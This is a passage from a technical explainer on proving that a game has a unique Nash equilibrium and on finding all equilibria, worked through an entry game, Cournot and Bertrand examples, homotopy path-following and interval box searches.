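If the firms have different values of $d$, only the product matters, because applying one firm's response and then the other's multiplies a difference by at most $|d_1 d_2|/16$. For the Walmart and Kmart estimates of 0.50 and −1.95, that bound is 0.06, so the estimated game has one equilibrium in every county.

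More players make the condition harder to meet. A Cournot firm with linear demand cuts its output by half of any increase in its rivals' total. With three firms, if both rivals each produce one more unit, the third produces one less, so the mapping no longer shrinks distances, even though the equilibrium is still unique. Watts (1996), in *On the uniqueness of equilibrium in cournot oligopoly and other games*, raises the same problem with general uniqueness results for games with concave payoffs.

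Games over time usually need very strong assumptions. In Blevins and Jeong's model, two firms get chances to enter or leave a market at random moments, on average $\lambda$ times a year each. Blevins and Jeong first show that the values of all equilibria lie in a bounded set, and then that the equilibrium mapping is a contraction on that set. With logistic shocks, the condition is

$$\rho > \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\lambda\,(U + \lambda\Psi)},$$

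where $\rho$ is the discount rate, $U$ is the largest difference in yearly profit between market states, and $\Psi$ is the difference between the one-off payoffs from leaving and entering. Suppose each firm gets one chance a year, a monopolist earns 1, two active firms earn nothing, and entry and exit are free. The discount rate must then exceed 71 per cent a year, while a standard one is 5 per cent or less. This theorem covers only 1.0 per cent of the cases in which their numerical search found a single equilibrium.

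Their second theorem gives a stronger result by assuming that firms recover the whole cost of entry when they leave. This assumption reduces the eight equilibrium equations to two. The equilibrium is then unique at every discount rate, provided that competition costs a firm less than $3.68\lambda$ a year. In the example it costs 1, so the equilibrium is unique even for very patient firms.

### Rosen's condition

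Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, uses the slopes of the payoffs. Let $g_i(x)$ be the slope of player $i$'s payoff in their own strategy. The game is diagonally strictly concave if there are positive weights $r_i$ such that, for any two different sets of strategies $x$ and $y$,

$$\sum_i r_i\,\big(g_i(x) - g_i(y)\big)\cdot(x_i - y_i) < 0.$$

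Suppose $x$ and $y$ are two different equilibria. At $x$, player $i$ cannot gain by moving towards $y_i$, so $g_i(x)\cdot(x_i - y_i) \ge 0$. At $y$, the player cannot gain by moving towards $x_i$, so $g_i(y)\cdot(x_i - y_i) \le 0$. Every term in the sum is therefore zero or positive, which contradicts the condition. The argument also holds for strategies at the edge of the allowed range.

To check the condition numerically, a program takes the matrix of derivatives of the weighted slopes $r_i g_i$, averages it with its transpose, and tests whether all eigenvalues of the result are negative. The condition holds if they are negative at every point of the strategy space. For $n$ Cournot firms with price $A - BQ$, where $Q$ is total output, the eigenvalues are $-B$ and $-(n+1)B$. These do not depend on the outputs, so for any number of firms, one calculation covers the whole space.

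The entry game fits this framework if each firm chooses its entry probability directly. A firm that enters with probability $p_i$ does so when its shock is most favourable, and its expected payoff is

$$p_i(a_i - d\,p_j) - p_i\ln p_i - (1-p_i)\ln(1-p_i).$$

The matrix to test is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -\dfrac{1}{p_1(1-p_1)} & -d \\[2ex] -d & -\dfrac{1}{p_2(1-p_2)} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries are at most −4, so both eigenvalues are negative everywhere when $d$ is below 4. When $d$ is above 4, the test fails at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$.

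The weights help when the players affect each other differently. For Walmart and Kmart, weights of 3.9 and 1 make the off-diagonal entries cancel, because $3.9 \times 0.50 = 1.95$. The same method works for any two effects of opposite sign, so Rosen's condition holds however large they are, whereas the contraction argument requires their product to be small.

### The P-matrix condition

A P-matrix is a square matrix whose principal minors are all positive. These are the determinant of the matrix and the determinants of the smaller matrices left after deleting some rows and the matching columns. In *The Jacobian Matrix and Global Univalence of Mappings*, Gale and Nikaidô (1965) show that if the Jacobian of a system of equations is a P-matrix at every point of a rectangle, no two points of the rectangle give the same residuals. The system therefore has at most one solution in the rectangle.

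When a P-matrix multiplies a nonzero vector, at least one nonzero component keeps its sign. A small move away from a solution therefore shifts at least one residual in the same direction as its unknown, making that residual nonzero. Gale and Nikaidô extend this local result to the whole rectangle.

The Jacobian of the entry game's residuals, which Newton's method also uses, has ones on the diagonal. Its determinant is $1 - d^2 s_1 s_2$, where $s_i = L_i(1-L_i)$ and $L_i$ is firm $i$'s best response. The determinant is positive everywhere if $d$ is below 4.

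A Jacobian determinant that is never zero does not by itself guarantee a single solution. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a system of three polynomials in three unknowns, found with the help of the AI system Claude Fable. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the system takes the same values at three different points. This disproves the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial systems with a constant nonzero determinant. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the example with a proof assistant in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

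*On univalence and P-matrices* proves that the full P-matrix condition is needed only on the boundary of the rectangle, provided that the determinant is positive inside. If the determinant is not positive inside, uniqueness can fail. In the entry game with $a_1 = a_2 = 2.5$ and $d = 5$, the Jacobian is a P-matrix on the whole boundary of the unit square, where its determinant is at least 0.56. But the determinant is −0.56 at the centre, and the game has three equilibria.

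### Counting signs: the index argument

A continuous function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1 crosses zero upwards one more time than it crosses downwards, so counting each upward crossing as +1 and each downward crossing as −1 gives a total of 1.

With several unknowns, the sign of the Jacobian's determinant at each solution replaces the direction of the crossing. These signs still add up to 1 if the determinant is nonzero at every solution and each residual has the right sign at the edges of the strategy space. The entry game meets the second condition because firm 1's residual, $p_1 - L(a_1 - d\,p_2)$, is negative when $p_1 = 0$ and positive when $p_1 = 1$, and the same holds for firm 2's residual.

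The total is fixed because we can gradually change the best-response mapping into one that sends every point to the same point $c$. Along the way, solutions can appear or vanish only in groups whose signs cancel, and none can leave through the edge, so the total stays the same. At the end the residuals are $p - c$, which are zero only at $p = c$, where the determinant is 1. The total is therefore 1 for the original mapping too.

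With $a_1 = a_2 = 3$ and $d = 6$, the count is:

| Equilibrium | Determinant | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| (0.929, 0.071) | 0.845 | + |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 | − |
| (0.071, 0.929) | 0.845 | + |

A researcher who had found only (0.5, 0.5) could conclude from its negative determinant that at least two other equilibria exist. The same reasoning shows that 4 is the largest bound on $d$ alone that guarantees a single equilibrium. For any $d > 4$, setting $a_1 = a_2 = d/2$ makes (0.5, 0.5) an equilibrium with determinant $1 - d^2/16$, which is negative, so other equilibria must exist.

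A positive determinant at the computed equilibrium does not rule out other equilibria. At (0.929, 0.071), the best responses have slopes of −0.39, both eigenvalues of Rosen's matrix are negative, and the Jacobian is a P-matrix, so the conditions all hold locally, yet the game has two other equilibria. To guarantee uniqueness, the contraction, Rosen and P-matrix conditions must hold across the strategy space. The index argument needs a positive determinant at every equilibrium, including any the researcher has not found, which in practice means bounding the determinant above zero wherever an equilibrium could be.

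### The index argument in Cournot games

Kolstad and Mathiesen (1986), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Uniqueness of a Cournot Equilibrium*, apply the argument to any number of firms. They take the Jacobian of the negatives of the firms' marginal profits, including only the firms that produce. The equilibrium is unique if and only if the determinant of this Jacobian is positive at every equilibrium.

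The theorem assumes that costs and demand are smooth, that total output is bounded, and that each firm's profit is pseudoconcave in its own output, so an output that satisfies the first-order conditions is a best response. It does not cover cases where a determinant is zero or where a firm is exactly indifferent about producing its first unit, like the earlier Cournot firm with a unit cost of 5.5.

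Let $P(Q)$ be the price at total output $Q$ and $C_j(q_j)$ the cost of firm $j$. When $C_j'' - P'$ is positive for every producing firm, the determinant has the same sign as

$$1 - \sum_j \frac{P'(Q) + q_j P''(Q)}{C_j''(q_j) - P'(Q)},$$

where the sum runs over those firms. With linear demand and constant unit costs, each term of the sum is −1, so the expression is $1 + n$ and the equilibrium is unique.

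Earlier uniqueness results often assumed that $P' + q_j P''$ is negative for every firm, which the formula shows is a stronger condition than necessary. Suppose buyers always spend a total of 1 on the product, so $P = 1/Q$, and the firms' unit costs are 1 and 3. The first-order conditions give a price of 4 and outputs of 3/16 and 1/16. For the first firm, $P' + q_1P''$ is $-16 + 24 = 8$, which is positive. But the two terms of the sum are 0.5 and −0.5, so the expression equals 1. The theorem does not apply here because the price is unbounded near zero output, but adding the two first-order conditions gives $P = 4$, so there is no second solution.

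Pseudoconcavity is essential because the signs are summed over all solutions of the first-order conditions, and without it some of these may not be equilibria. In the earlier Cournot game with falling unit costs, firm 1 earns $(q_1 - q_2 - 2)\,q_1$, and outputs lie between 0 and 5. The first-order conditions, including those at the limits, have nine solutions. Five have a plus sign and four a minus sign, so the total is 1, as it should be, but only (5, 0) and (0, 5) are equilibria.

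The phrase "necessary and sufficient" can also mislead, since the condition refers to equilibria that the researcher may not know. In *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the existence of a unique Cournot equilibrium*, Quartieri (2008) calls several aspects of the approach debatable and reformulates the question for sets of oligopolies instead of single ones.

### One equilibrium without meeting the conditions

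With $a_1 = a_2 = 0$ and $d = 5$, the contraction, Rosen and P-matrix conditions all fail on the unit square, but the game has only one equilibrium, at about 0.236 for each firm.

One can prove this by narrowing down where an equilibrium can be. A firm's rival enters with a probability between 0 and 1, so the firm's own entry probability lies between $L(-5) = 0.007$ and $L(0) = 0.5$. Since this holds for both firms, each best response must lie between $L(-2.5) = 0.076$ and $L(-0.033) = 0.492$. Repeating this step narrows the range to 0.197 to 0.272 after fifteen rounds. In that range the slope of a best response is at most 0.99 in absolute value, so the best-response mapping is a contraction on the remaining square and has only one fixed point there.

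In the entry game with positive $d$, this procedure can also detect multiple equilibria. Each best response falls as the rival's probability rises, so two corners of the final region are equilibria, and the region shrinks to a point exactly when the equilibrium is unique. With $a_1 = a_2 = 3$ and $d = 6$, the range for each probability stops shrinking at 0.071 to 0.929, and these endpoints are the probabilities in the two asymmetric equilibria. Doing the computation in interval arithmetic makes the result a proof.

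Economists have complained about strong uniqueness conditions since at least 1972, when Gerard Debreu called all the known conditions for competitive markets "exceedingly strong" (Hosoya 2022, *On the Uniqueness and Stability of the Equilibrium Price in Quasi-Linear Economies*).

### Why a grid check is weaker than a proof

A condition that must hold everywhere involves infinitely many points. In the entry game, the researcher can check them all with algebra, because $p(1-p)$ has a known maximum. In a larger model, the researcher may only be able to check the condition on a grid, and it may still fail between grid points.

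Let $d = 4.01$ and $a_1 = a_2 = 2.005$. The game has three equilibria, at (0.5, 0.5), (0.543, 0.457) and (0.457, 0.543), but a grid check can miss the violation of the uniqueness condition. If the unit square is divided into 100 equal cells, the determinant $1 - d^2 s_1 s_2$ is positive at the centre of every cell, with a lowest value of 0.015. It is negative only within about 0.035 of the middle of the square, and the nearest grid point is 0.07 away.

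A bound on how fast the determinant changes would have revealed the problem. Here the determinant can change by at most $0.0241\,d^3$, or about 1.55, per unit of either probability, so it could fall by up to 0.155 between the centre of a cell and its corner. That is ten times the lowest value on the grid. With $d = 3$ and $a_1 = a_2 = 1.5$, the lowest grid value is 0.44 and the possible fall is only 0.065, so the 100 evaluations and the bound together prove that the determinant is positive everywhere. Interval arithmetic can also supply such bounds, one cell at a time.

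### Sum-of-squares certificates

Some conditions can be proved over a continuous range with a single identity. For example,

$$x^4 - 4x + 3 = (x^2 - 1)^2 + 2(x-1)^2.$$

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so the polynomial is never negative, and anyone can check this by multiplying out.

A computer finds such identities by writing the polynomial as $m^{\mathsf T} Q\,m$, where $m$ is a list of powers of $x$ and $Q$ is a symmetric matrix. For this example,

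$$m = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ x \\ x^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -2 & -c \\ -2 & 2c & 0 \\ -c & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The terms in $c$ cancel, so every value of $c$ gives the same polynomial. If $Q$ has no negative eigenvalue, which here happens only at $c = 1$, the polynomial can be written as a sum of squares. Searching for such a matrix is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

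The same idea can prove Rosen's condition. Suppose player 1 chooses $x$ and earns $-x^4 - x^2 - xz$, while player 2 chooses $z$ and earns $-z^2 - xz$. With equal weights, the condition holds if the following expression is positive for all $x$ and all $(v_1, v_2)$ other than (0, 0):

$$(12x^2 + 2)v_1^2 + 2v_1v_2 + 2v_2^2 = 12x^2v_1^2 + v_1^2 + v_2^2 + (v_1+v_2)^2.$$

The right-hand side shows that it is, so the game has at most one equilibrium.

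*Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general method for games with polynomial payoffs. In this paper, a game is monotone if it satisfies Rosen's inequality with equal weights and "$\le$" in place of "$<$". If the eigenvalues in Rosen's matrix test are negative at every point, the game is strictly monotone and its equilibrium is unique.

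Leon and colleagues prove that deciding whether a game is concave or monotone is NP-hard once some player's payoff has degree three or more in their own strategy.

They therefore use a sequence of semidefinite programs instead of an exact test. Each one computes an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of Rosen's matrix over the strategy space. Higher levels of the sequence allow squares of higher degree, so the bound never gets worse and converges to the true value. A negative bound proves that the game is strictly monotone, and for every strictly monotone game the bound becomes negative at some finite level. Monotone games that are not strictly monotone have zero volume among polynomial games of a given degree, so in this sense the method certifies almost all monotone games.

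The theorem does not limit how high the level must be. A positive bound is therefore inconclusive, because the game may not be monotone or may need a higher level.

For a two-player game with payoffs of degree four, the program returned a bound of −1 in about 0.05 seconds. The programs grow quickly with the number of variables and the degree, and Leon and colleagues quote a practical limit of about a dozen variables for polynomials of degree four or six. They also compute the nearest game that their method can certify, which took 37.5 seconds for a game of degree eight. For a game with no equilibrium, the nearest certified game had payoff coefficients that differed from the original's by as much as 10, so its equilibrium reveals little about the original game. Semidefinite solvers round their results, so a bound very close to zero needs a separate exact check.

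The entry game's payoffs contain logarithms, so the method does not apply directly, but a similar certificate is easy to write by hand:

$$\frac{v_1^2}{p_1(1-p_1)} + 2d\,v_1v_2 + \frac{v_2^2}{p_2(1-p_2)} = d\,(v_1+v_2)^2 + (4-d)(v_1^2+v_2^2) + \sum_i \frac{(1-2p_i)^2}{p_i(1-p_i)}\,v_i^2.$$

For $d$ between 0 and 4, every term on the right is zero or positive, and the second term is zero only if $v_1 = v_2 = 0$. This proves Rosen's condition for all entry probabilities.

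For $d = 5$, no such certificate exists on the whole unit square, because Rosen's condition fails at (0.5, 0.5). But when $a_1 = a_2 = 0$, every equilibrium has both $p_i$ between 0.197 and 0.272. In that range, $1/(p_i(1-p_i))$ is at least 5.05, which is more than $d$, so the condition holds.

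## How can all the equilibria of a game be found?

When none of the uniqueness conditions holds, the researcher has to search for further equilibria at the chosen parameter values. Datta explains in *Finding All Nash Equilibria of a Finite Game Using Polynomial Algebra* why the search should cover all of them, since a researcher who knows only some may predict the wrong outcome if the players settle on one of the others.

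A search from many starting points can be used for almost any game, but it cannot prove that every equilibrium has been found. Methods that can prove this work only for small games or equations of a special form.

### Many starting points

A multi-start search runs a solver from many random starting points and counts the distinct solutions. If a share $q$ of the starting points leads to an equilibrium, then $m$ independent starts all miss it with probability $(1-q)^m$. With $q = 0.001$, this probability is 37 per cent for 1,000 starts and 0.7 per cent for 5,000. Getting it below 5 per cent takes about $3/q$ starts, here 3,000.

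The researcher does not know $q$ but can use the rule to estimate an upper bound for it. If 1,000 starts all end at the same point, a second equilibrium that attracts more than 0.3 per cent of starts is unlikely, but one that attracts fewer may well exist.

Even in the entry game, the share of random starts that reach a given equilibrium can be very small. With $a_1 = 29.7$, $a_2 = 19.6$ and $d = 30$, the game has equilibria at about (1.000, 0.00003), (0.500, 0.990) and (0.437, 0.9985). If the firms take turns responding and firm 1 goes first, only the starting value of $p_2$ matters. Values below 0.990 lead to the first equilibrium and values above it to the third. Only one random start in a hundred reaches the third, so a search with 100 starts misses it 36 per cent of the time. Practically no start reaches (0.500, 0.990), which is unstable under this iteration, so it helps to run Newton's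 method as well.

Gambit, a free software package for game theory, can search for equilibria by starting from random points and minimizing a function that is zero only at equilibria. This search may not find all the equilibria, or even any, according to Gambit's documentation page *Equilibrium computation*.

Deflation makes the search more efficient by keeping the solver from returning to known solutions. The program divides the residual by the distance to each known solution, so the residual is no longer zero there. In the entry game with $a_1 = a_2 = 3$ and $d = 6$, Newton's method applied to $f(p) = p - L(3 - 6L(3-6p))$ from $p = 0.4$ converges to 0.5. After division by $p - 0.5$, the iterates from the same start are 0.094, 0.072 and 0.071, and the last is the entry probability in another equilibrium. Once the program has divided out all three solutions, no zeros remain and Newton's method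 fails. But it can also fail when solutions remain, so failure doesn't prove that all of them have been found.

Kotsireas and colleagues also describe a method, due to Picard, that counts solutions without finding them. For one equation, the method plots the point $(f(p), f'(p))$ as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. The point crosses the vertical axis at each solution. It crosses from left to right in the upper half of the plane if $f$ is rising, and from right to left in the lower half if $f$ is falling. Both crossings are clockwise, so they never cancel. For the function above, the point starts 3.9 degrees to the left of the upper vertical axis, turns clockwise by 367.8 degrees, and ends 3.9 degrees to the right of the axis, so it crosses the axis three times. A computer can calculate the total turn as an integral, and a rough value is enough because the number of solutions must be a whole number.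 But near a fold the point passes close to the origin and turns very quickly, so a coarse calculation can miss two solutions.

With several unknowns, Picard's method adds an unknown $y$ and the equation $y \det J = 0$. Each solution then contributes $+1$ to the index count, so the total is the number of solutions. The method assumes that no solution lies on the boundary and that $\det J$ is nonzero at every solution.

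### Finite games: trying every support

In a game with finitely many actions, the support of a strategy is the set of actions played with positive probability. If the researcher knew each player's support, the equilibrium would be easy to find, because a player who randomises must earn the same from every action in the support. Support enumeration therefore tries every possible combination of supports.

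*Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (2021) gives an example in which player 1 has three actions and player 2 has two. Player 1's first action always gives a payoff of 3. The second gives 2 or 5, depending on whether player 2 uses the first or second action. If player 1 uses only the first two actions, player 2's probabilities $y_1$ and $y_2$ must satisfy $3y_1 + 3y_2 = 2y_1 + 5y_2$, which gives $y = (2/3, 1/3)$. Player 1's third action then has an expected payoff of 2, less than the 3 from the other two, so player 1 has no reason to use it. Player 2's payoffs determine player 1's probabilities in the same way. If a probability is negative, or an unused action has a higher payoff than the ones in use, the program rejects that pair of supports.

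A game with two players and ten actions each has 1,046,529 pairs of supports. Unless the game has special ties between payoffs, the two players' supports have the same size in any equilibrium, which leaves 184,755 pairs.

Some two-player games have a continuum of equilibria. The set of equilibria is then a union of convex pieces, and a program can describe it completely by listing the corner points of each piece. Gambit has a routine for this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), a paper on players that are computer programs, uses the program lrsNash, which works with exact fractions and so lists the corner points without rounding errors.

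With three or more players, the conditions for each support are polynomial equations. Turocy (2007), in *Towards a Black-Box Solver for Finite Games*, combined Gambit with PHCpack, a program for solving polynomial systems. The combined program skips a support if one of its actions always pays less than another action of the same player, whatever the rivals do within their own supports. These are averages for games with random payoffs on a single 2.8 GHz processor:

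| Game | Supports examined | Equilibria | Other solutions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, 2 actions each | 3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.03 s |
| 3 players, 3 actions each | 55 | 4.7 | 112 | 1.8 s |
| 3 players, 5 actions each | 12,616 | 28 | 94,374 | 1.9 hours |
| 5 players, 2 actions each | 55 | 7.3 | 196 | 4.6 s |
| 8 players, 2 actions each | 3,123 | 78 | 106,185 | 14 hours |

Going from seven players to eight multiplied the time by 27. A faster computer would therefore add only a player or two.

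Knowledge about the game can narrow the search much more. Turocy describes an experiment in which four players each chose one of 21 levels of demand, so each player had 2,097,151 possible supports. Each player's payoff had a single peak in their own demand, so a player could randomise only between two neighbouring levels, which left 20 such pairs per player. The researchers found no equilibrium with randomisation, and later proved that there was none.

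Turocy's program finds isolated equilibria. It can warn that a game with three or more players may have a continuum of equilibria, but it doesn't describe the continuum.

### Why no fast method is likely

Gilboa and Zemel (1989) proved in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* that deciding whether a finite game has a unique equilibrium is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for this question would also let us solve thousands of other problems quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

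The proof uses the hard problem of deciding whether a network of $n$ points, some joined by lines, contains a clique, which is a set of $k$ points that are all joined to each other. Gilboa and Zemel turn this problem into a two-player game in which each player names a point. Both earn $1 + \varepsilon$ if they name the same point, 1 if their points are joined, and 0 otherwise, with $\varepsilon = 1/(nk)$. Further actions let a player gain if the other names any point too often, which forces the players to spread their choices over at least $k$ points. Each player also has a safe action that guarantees $1 + \varepsilon/k$ and lowers the other player's payoff if they don't choose it too.

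It is always an equilibrium for both players to choose the safe action. If the network contains a clique of size $k$, the players can also each name its points with probability $1/k$. They then earn

$$\tfrac1k(1+\varepsilon) + \tfrac{k-1}{k} = 1 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{k},$$

the same as from the safe action, so this is a second equilibrium. Without such a clique, the players sometimes name points that are not joined and earn less than the safe action guarantees. The equilibrium is therefore unique exactly when the network has no clique of size $k$. One equilibrium of this game is obvious, and the hard part is to find out whether there is another.

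In a two-player game, showing a second equilibrium is a short proof that the first is not unique, but no known type of short proof establishes uniqueness in every game.

Counting equilibria is hard too. *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, shows how to turn any logical formula into a symmetric two-player game that has one equilibrium for each way of making the formula true, plus one more. For example, the formula "$x_1$ or not $x_2$, and $x_2$ or not $x_1$" is true when both variables are true or both are false, so its game has three equilibria. A fast way to count equilibria would therefore also be a fast way to count the solutions of any formula.

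With three or more players, many questions about equilibria amount to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists many that are as hard as the general problem of deciding this for any such system, including whether a three-player game has an equilibrium whose probabilities meet given restrictions. *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (2020) notes that the general problem can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, though it may take extremely long.

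A particular small game may still be easy. Gilboa and Zemel's paper also contains a fast test that sometimes proves a game has only one Nash equilibrium. The test uses correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player their part, and nobody gains by disobeying. These conditions are linear, so a computer can quickly decide whether a game has only one correlated equilibrium. If it does, it also has only one Nash equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium.

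Suppose two players each show a coin, and player 1 wins if the sides match while player 2 wins if they differ. Let $p_{HT}$ be the probability that the mediator tells player 1 to show heads and player 2 to show tails. The four conditions for obeying are

$$p_{HH} \ge p_{HT} \ge p_{TT} \ge p_{TH} \ge p_{HH},$$

so all four probabilities are 1/4. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for each player to show heads half the time. The test can fail to prove uniqueness, because a game with one Nash equilibrium may have many correlated ones.

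### Polynomial equations: following every path

Games with continuous strategies have no finite list of supports. But if their first-order conditions are polynomials, a computer can find all the solutions by homotopy, which gradually turns an easy system with known solutions into the game's own system.

For one unknown, let $f$ be the polynomial to solve, with degree $k$. The polynomial $g(z) = z^k - 1$ has the same degree, and its $k$ complex solutions are known. The program solves

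$$H(t, z) = (1-t)\,g(z) + t\,f(z) = 0$$

while $t$ goes from 0 to 1. It starts a path at each solution of $g$. At every step it predicts where the solution moves and corrects the prediction with Newton's method.

The calculation uses complex numbers, even though equilibria are real, because a polynomial of degree $k$ always has $k$ complex solutions, counting repeated ones. Real solutions can disappear along the way. Halfway from $z^2 - 1$ to $5 - z^2$, for example, the mixture is the constant 2, which has no real or complex solutions, so both paths break off. Multiplying the starting polynomial $g$ by a random complex number of size 1 prevents such breaks with probability 1. If that number is $i$, the solutions halfway are $\pm(1.82 + 0.55i)$, and the paths go smoothly from $\pm 1$ to $\pm\sqrt 5$.

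For several equations, the number of paths is the product of their degrees, the Bezout number. Each path either ends at a solution or runs off to infinity, and every isolated solution is the end of at least one path. A program that follows all the paths correctly therefore finds every isolated solution. A start system that resembles the target system needs fewer paths. For finite games, Datta starts from specially constructed games whose solutions are known.

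### A pricing game with two equilibria

Judd, Renner and Schmedders (2012), in *Finding all pure-strategy equilibria in games with continuous strategies*, apply this method to a price-setting (Bertrand) game. Firms $x$ and $y$ sell similar products at a unit cost of 1. Each has loyal customers who buy only from that firm, and who demand $50 - p$ units at price $p$. A third group, whose size is $n = 2700$, buys both products and reacts strongly to prices. Firm $x$'s profit is

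$$(p_x - 1)\left(50 - p_x + \frac{n}{p_x^3\,Z}\right), \qquad Z = \sqrt{p_x^{-2} + p_y^{-2}},$$

and firm $y$'s is the same with the labels swapped. A firm can set a high price and sell mainly to its loyal customers, or a low price and sell to the large group.

The first-order conditions contain the square root $Z$. Judd and colleagues treat $Z$ as a third unknown, and clear the fractions to obtain

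$$-p_x^2 - p_y^2 + Z^2p_x^2p_y^2 = 0,$$

$$-2700 + 2700p_x + 8100Z^2p_x^2 - 5400Z^2p_x^3 + 51Z^3p_x^6 - 2Z^3p_x^7 = 0,$$

and the matching equation for $p_y$. The degrees are 6, 10 and 10, so there are 600 paths. Of these, 538 go to infinity and 62 end at finite solutions, 18 of which are real. Nine of the real solutions contain a negative number and make no economic sense. The other nine, counting mirror images, are:

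| Prices | Result |
|---|---|
| (8.076, 8.076) | fails the second-order conditions |
| (2.036, 5.631) and mirror image | fails the second-order conditions |
| (7.698, 24.259) and mirror image | fails the second-order conditions |
| (1.757, 1.757) | a firm earns 505, but would earn 607 at a price of 25.22 |
| (22.987, 22.987) | a firm earns 673, but would earn about 724 at a price near 2.17 |
| (2.168, 25.157) and mirror image | equilibrium |

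Four solutions pass the second-order conditions, and two of them are equilibria. To check for profitable deviations, Judd and colleagues hold the rival's price fixed and use the same method to find all the solutions of one firm's first-order condition. That firm's most profitable price must be among these solutions, so the check will find a profitable deviation if one exists.

In the equilibrium (2.168, 25.157), firm $x$ earns about 724 and firm $y$ about 609. If firm $y$ also set a low price, it would earn at most about 551. Newton's method from random starting points might also find all nine positive solutions, but it couldn't rule out a tenth.

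The number of equilibria without randomisation changes with the size of the third group. Judd and colleagues obtained these ranges by following the real solutions as $n$ changes:

| $n$ | Equilibria | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 2,470 | 1 | both high |
| 2,471 to 2,480 | 0 | |
| 2,481 to 3,020 | 2 | one high, one low |
| 3,021 to 3,317 | 0 | |
| 3,318 to 3,400 | 1 | both low |

The first gap arises because neither pattern of prices is an equilibrium. At $n = 2475$, if both firms charge about 23, one of them gains slightly by cutting its price to about 2.2. The rival then raises its price to about 25, and the first firm does better by returning to a high price. In the second gap, the firm with the high price gains by cutting it, and the other firm then gains by raising its price. There may still be an equilibrium in which the firms choose prices at random, but this method does not search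 for one.

### What the path method cannot do

The equations must be polynomials or convertible into polynomials. The entry game's equations contain exponentials of the unknowns, so the method doesn't apply. Irrational exponents are also excluded, and even rational ones can be hard to clear. In the Bertrand game, the exponents depend on how easily customers switch between the products. Setting this parameter to 3 produces a square root, which one extra unknown can replace. Setting it to 3.1 would produce exponents of −21/10 and −11/21, and clearing these would enormously raise the polynomials' degrees and the number of paths.

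Path tracking can also fail numerically. With ordinary precision, 268 of the 600 paths in the Bertrand game failed, because the equations have a continuum of solutions at infinity. When the program used more digits as needed (adaptive precision), no path failed, and it found the same 62 finite solutions. The guarantee of finding every solution applies to exact paths, so a researcher should check how many paths failed before calling the list complete. Treating the three unknowns as separate groups when setting up the start system cut the number of paths from 600 to 182.

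Games played over time quickly produce too many paths to follow. Judd and colleagues study two firms that invest to lower their unit costs, which can also rise by chance. With two possible costs per firm, the game has 16 equations of degree 4, which gives $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, paths. By assuming that the firms use mirror-image strategies and grouping the unknowns, they reduced this to 3,328 paths. A laptop followed these in 1 hour and 40 minutes and found 589 finite solutions, of which 44 were real and one made economic sense.

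With three possible costs, they had to follow about 1.6 million paths, which took over a week on one processor core. They again found one equilibrium. Both calculations assumed that the firms use the same strategy, so neither rules out an equilibrium in which the firms use different strategies. The larger calculation also left out solutions where the Jacobian is singular.

A related game is much easier to solve because costs can only fall. The program can start from the state in which both firms have reached the lowest cost and work backwards, solving a small system of equations for each state. It solved a game with 100 states in 48 minutes. Each system had exactly one real positive solution, so the Markov perfect equilibrium is unique.

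In 2012, the practical limit was a few dozen equations, depending on their degrees. Paths don't depend on each other, so many processors can share the work, but models with as many as 1,800 equations were still far too large.

### Eliminating unknowns

Computer algebra solves polynomial systems exactly. A program replaces the original polynomials with a Gröbner basis, a set of polynomials that has the same solutions. It can usually choose the basis so that one polynomial contains only one unknown. It then solves for that unknown and substitutes the result into the others, much like elimination for linear equations.

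Suppose player 1 chooses $x$ and earns $-x^4 + bx^2 - xz$, while player 2 chooses $z$ and earns $-z^2 - xz$. With $b = -1$, this is the game whose uniqueness the sum-of-squares certificate proved. The second first-order condition gives $z = -x/2$, and substituting this into the first gives

$$x\,(8x^2 - 4b - 1) = 0.$$

For any $b$ up to $-1/4$, the only real solution is $x = 0$. For $b$ between $-1/4$ and 0, both payoffs are still concave and the game has three equilibria. At $b = -0.1$ they are (0, 0), (0.274, −0.137) and (−0.274, 0.137).

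Unlike homotopy, elimination can keep a parameter as a symbol and so cover all its values at once. But Judd and colleagues note that elimination can solve only rather small systems, and Turocy cites tests by Datta in which path following outperformed it on finite games.

*Nash Equilibrium Problems of Polynomials* (2020) gives a third approach to polynomial games, which uses semidefinite programs like those for sum-of-squares certificates. This approach can find all the equilibria if there are finitely many, and can detect when a game has none.

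### Searching box by box

A box search works for equations that are not polynomials, including those of the entry game. It divides the strategy space into boxes and computes bounds on the equations over each one. If the bounds show that a box contains no solution, the search discards it. If an interval test proves that a box contains exactly one solution, the search counts it. Otherwise it splits the box and tests each part.

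In the entry game with $a_1 = a_2 = 3$ and $d = 6$, an equilibrium satisfies $p = g(p)$, where $p$ is firm 1's probability and $g(p) = L(3 - 6L(3-6p))$. Since $g$ is increasing, its values at the ends of an interval bound it everywhere in between. On the interval from 0.1 to 0.2, $g$ lies between 0.075 and 0.105. This overlaps the interval, so the program has to split it. The final result is:

| $p$ | Range of $g(p)$ | Solutions |
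|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.062 to 0.076 | exactly one |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.075 to 0.088 | none |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0.087 to 0.105 | none |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.104 to 0.167 | none |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.166 to 0.295 | none |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.294 to 0.706 | exactly one |

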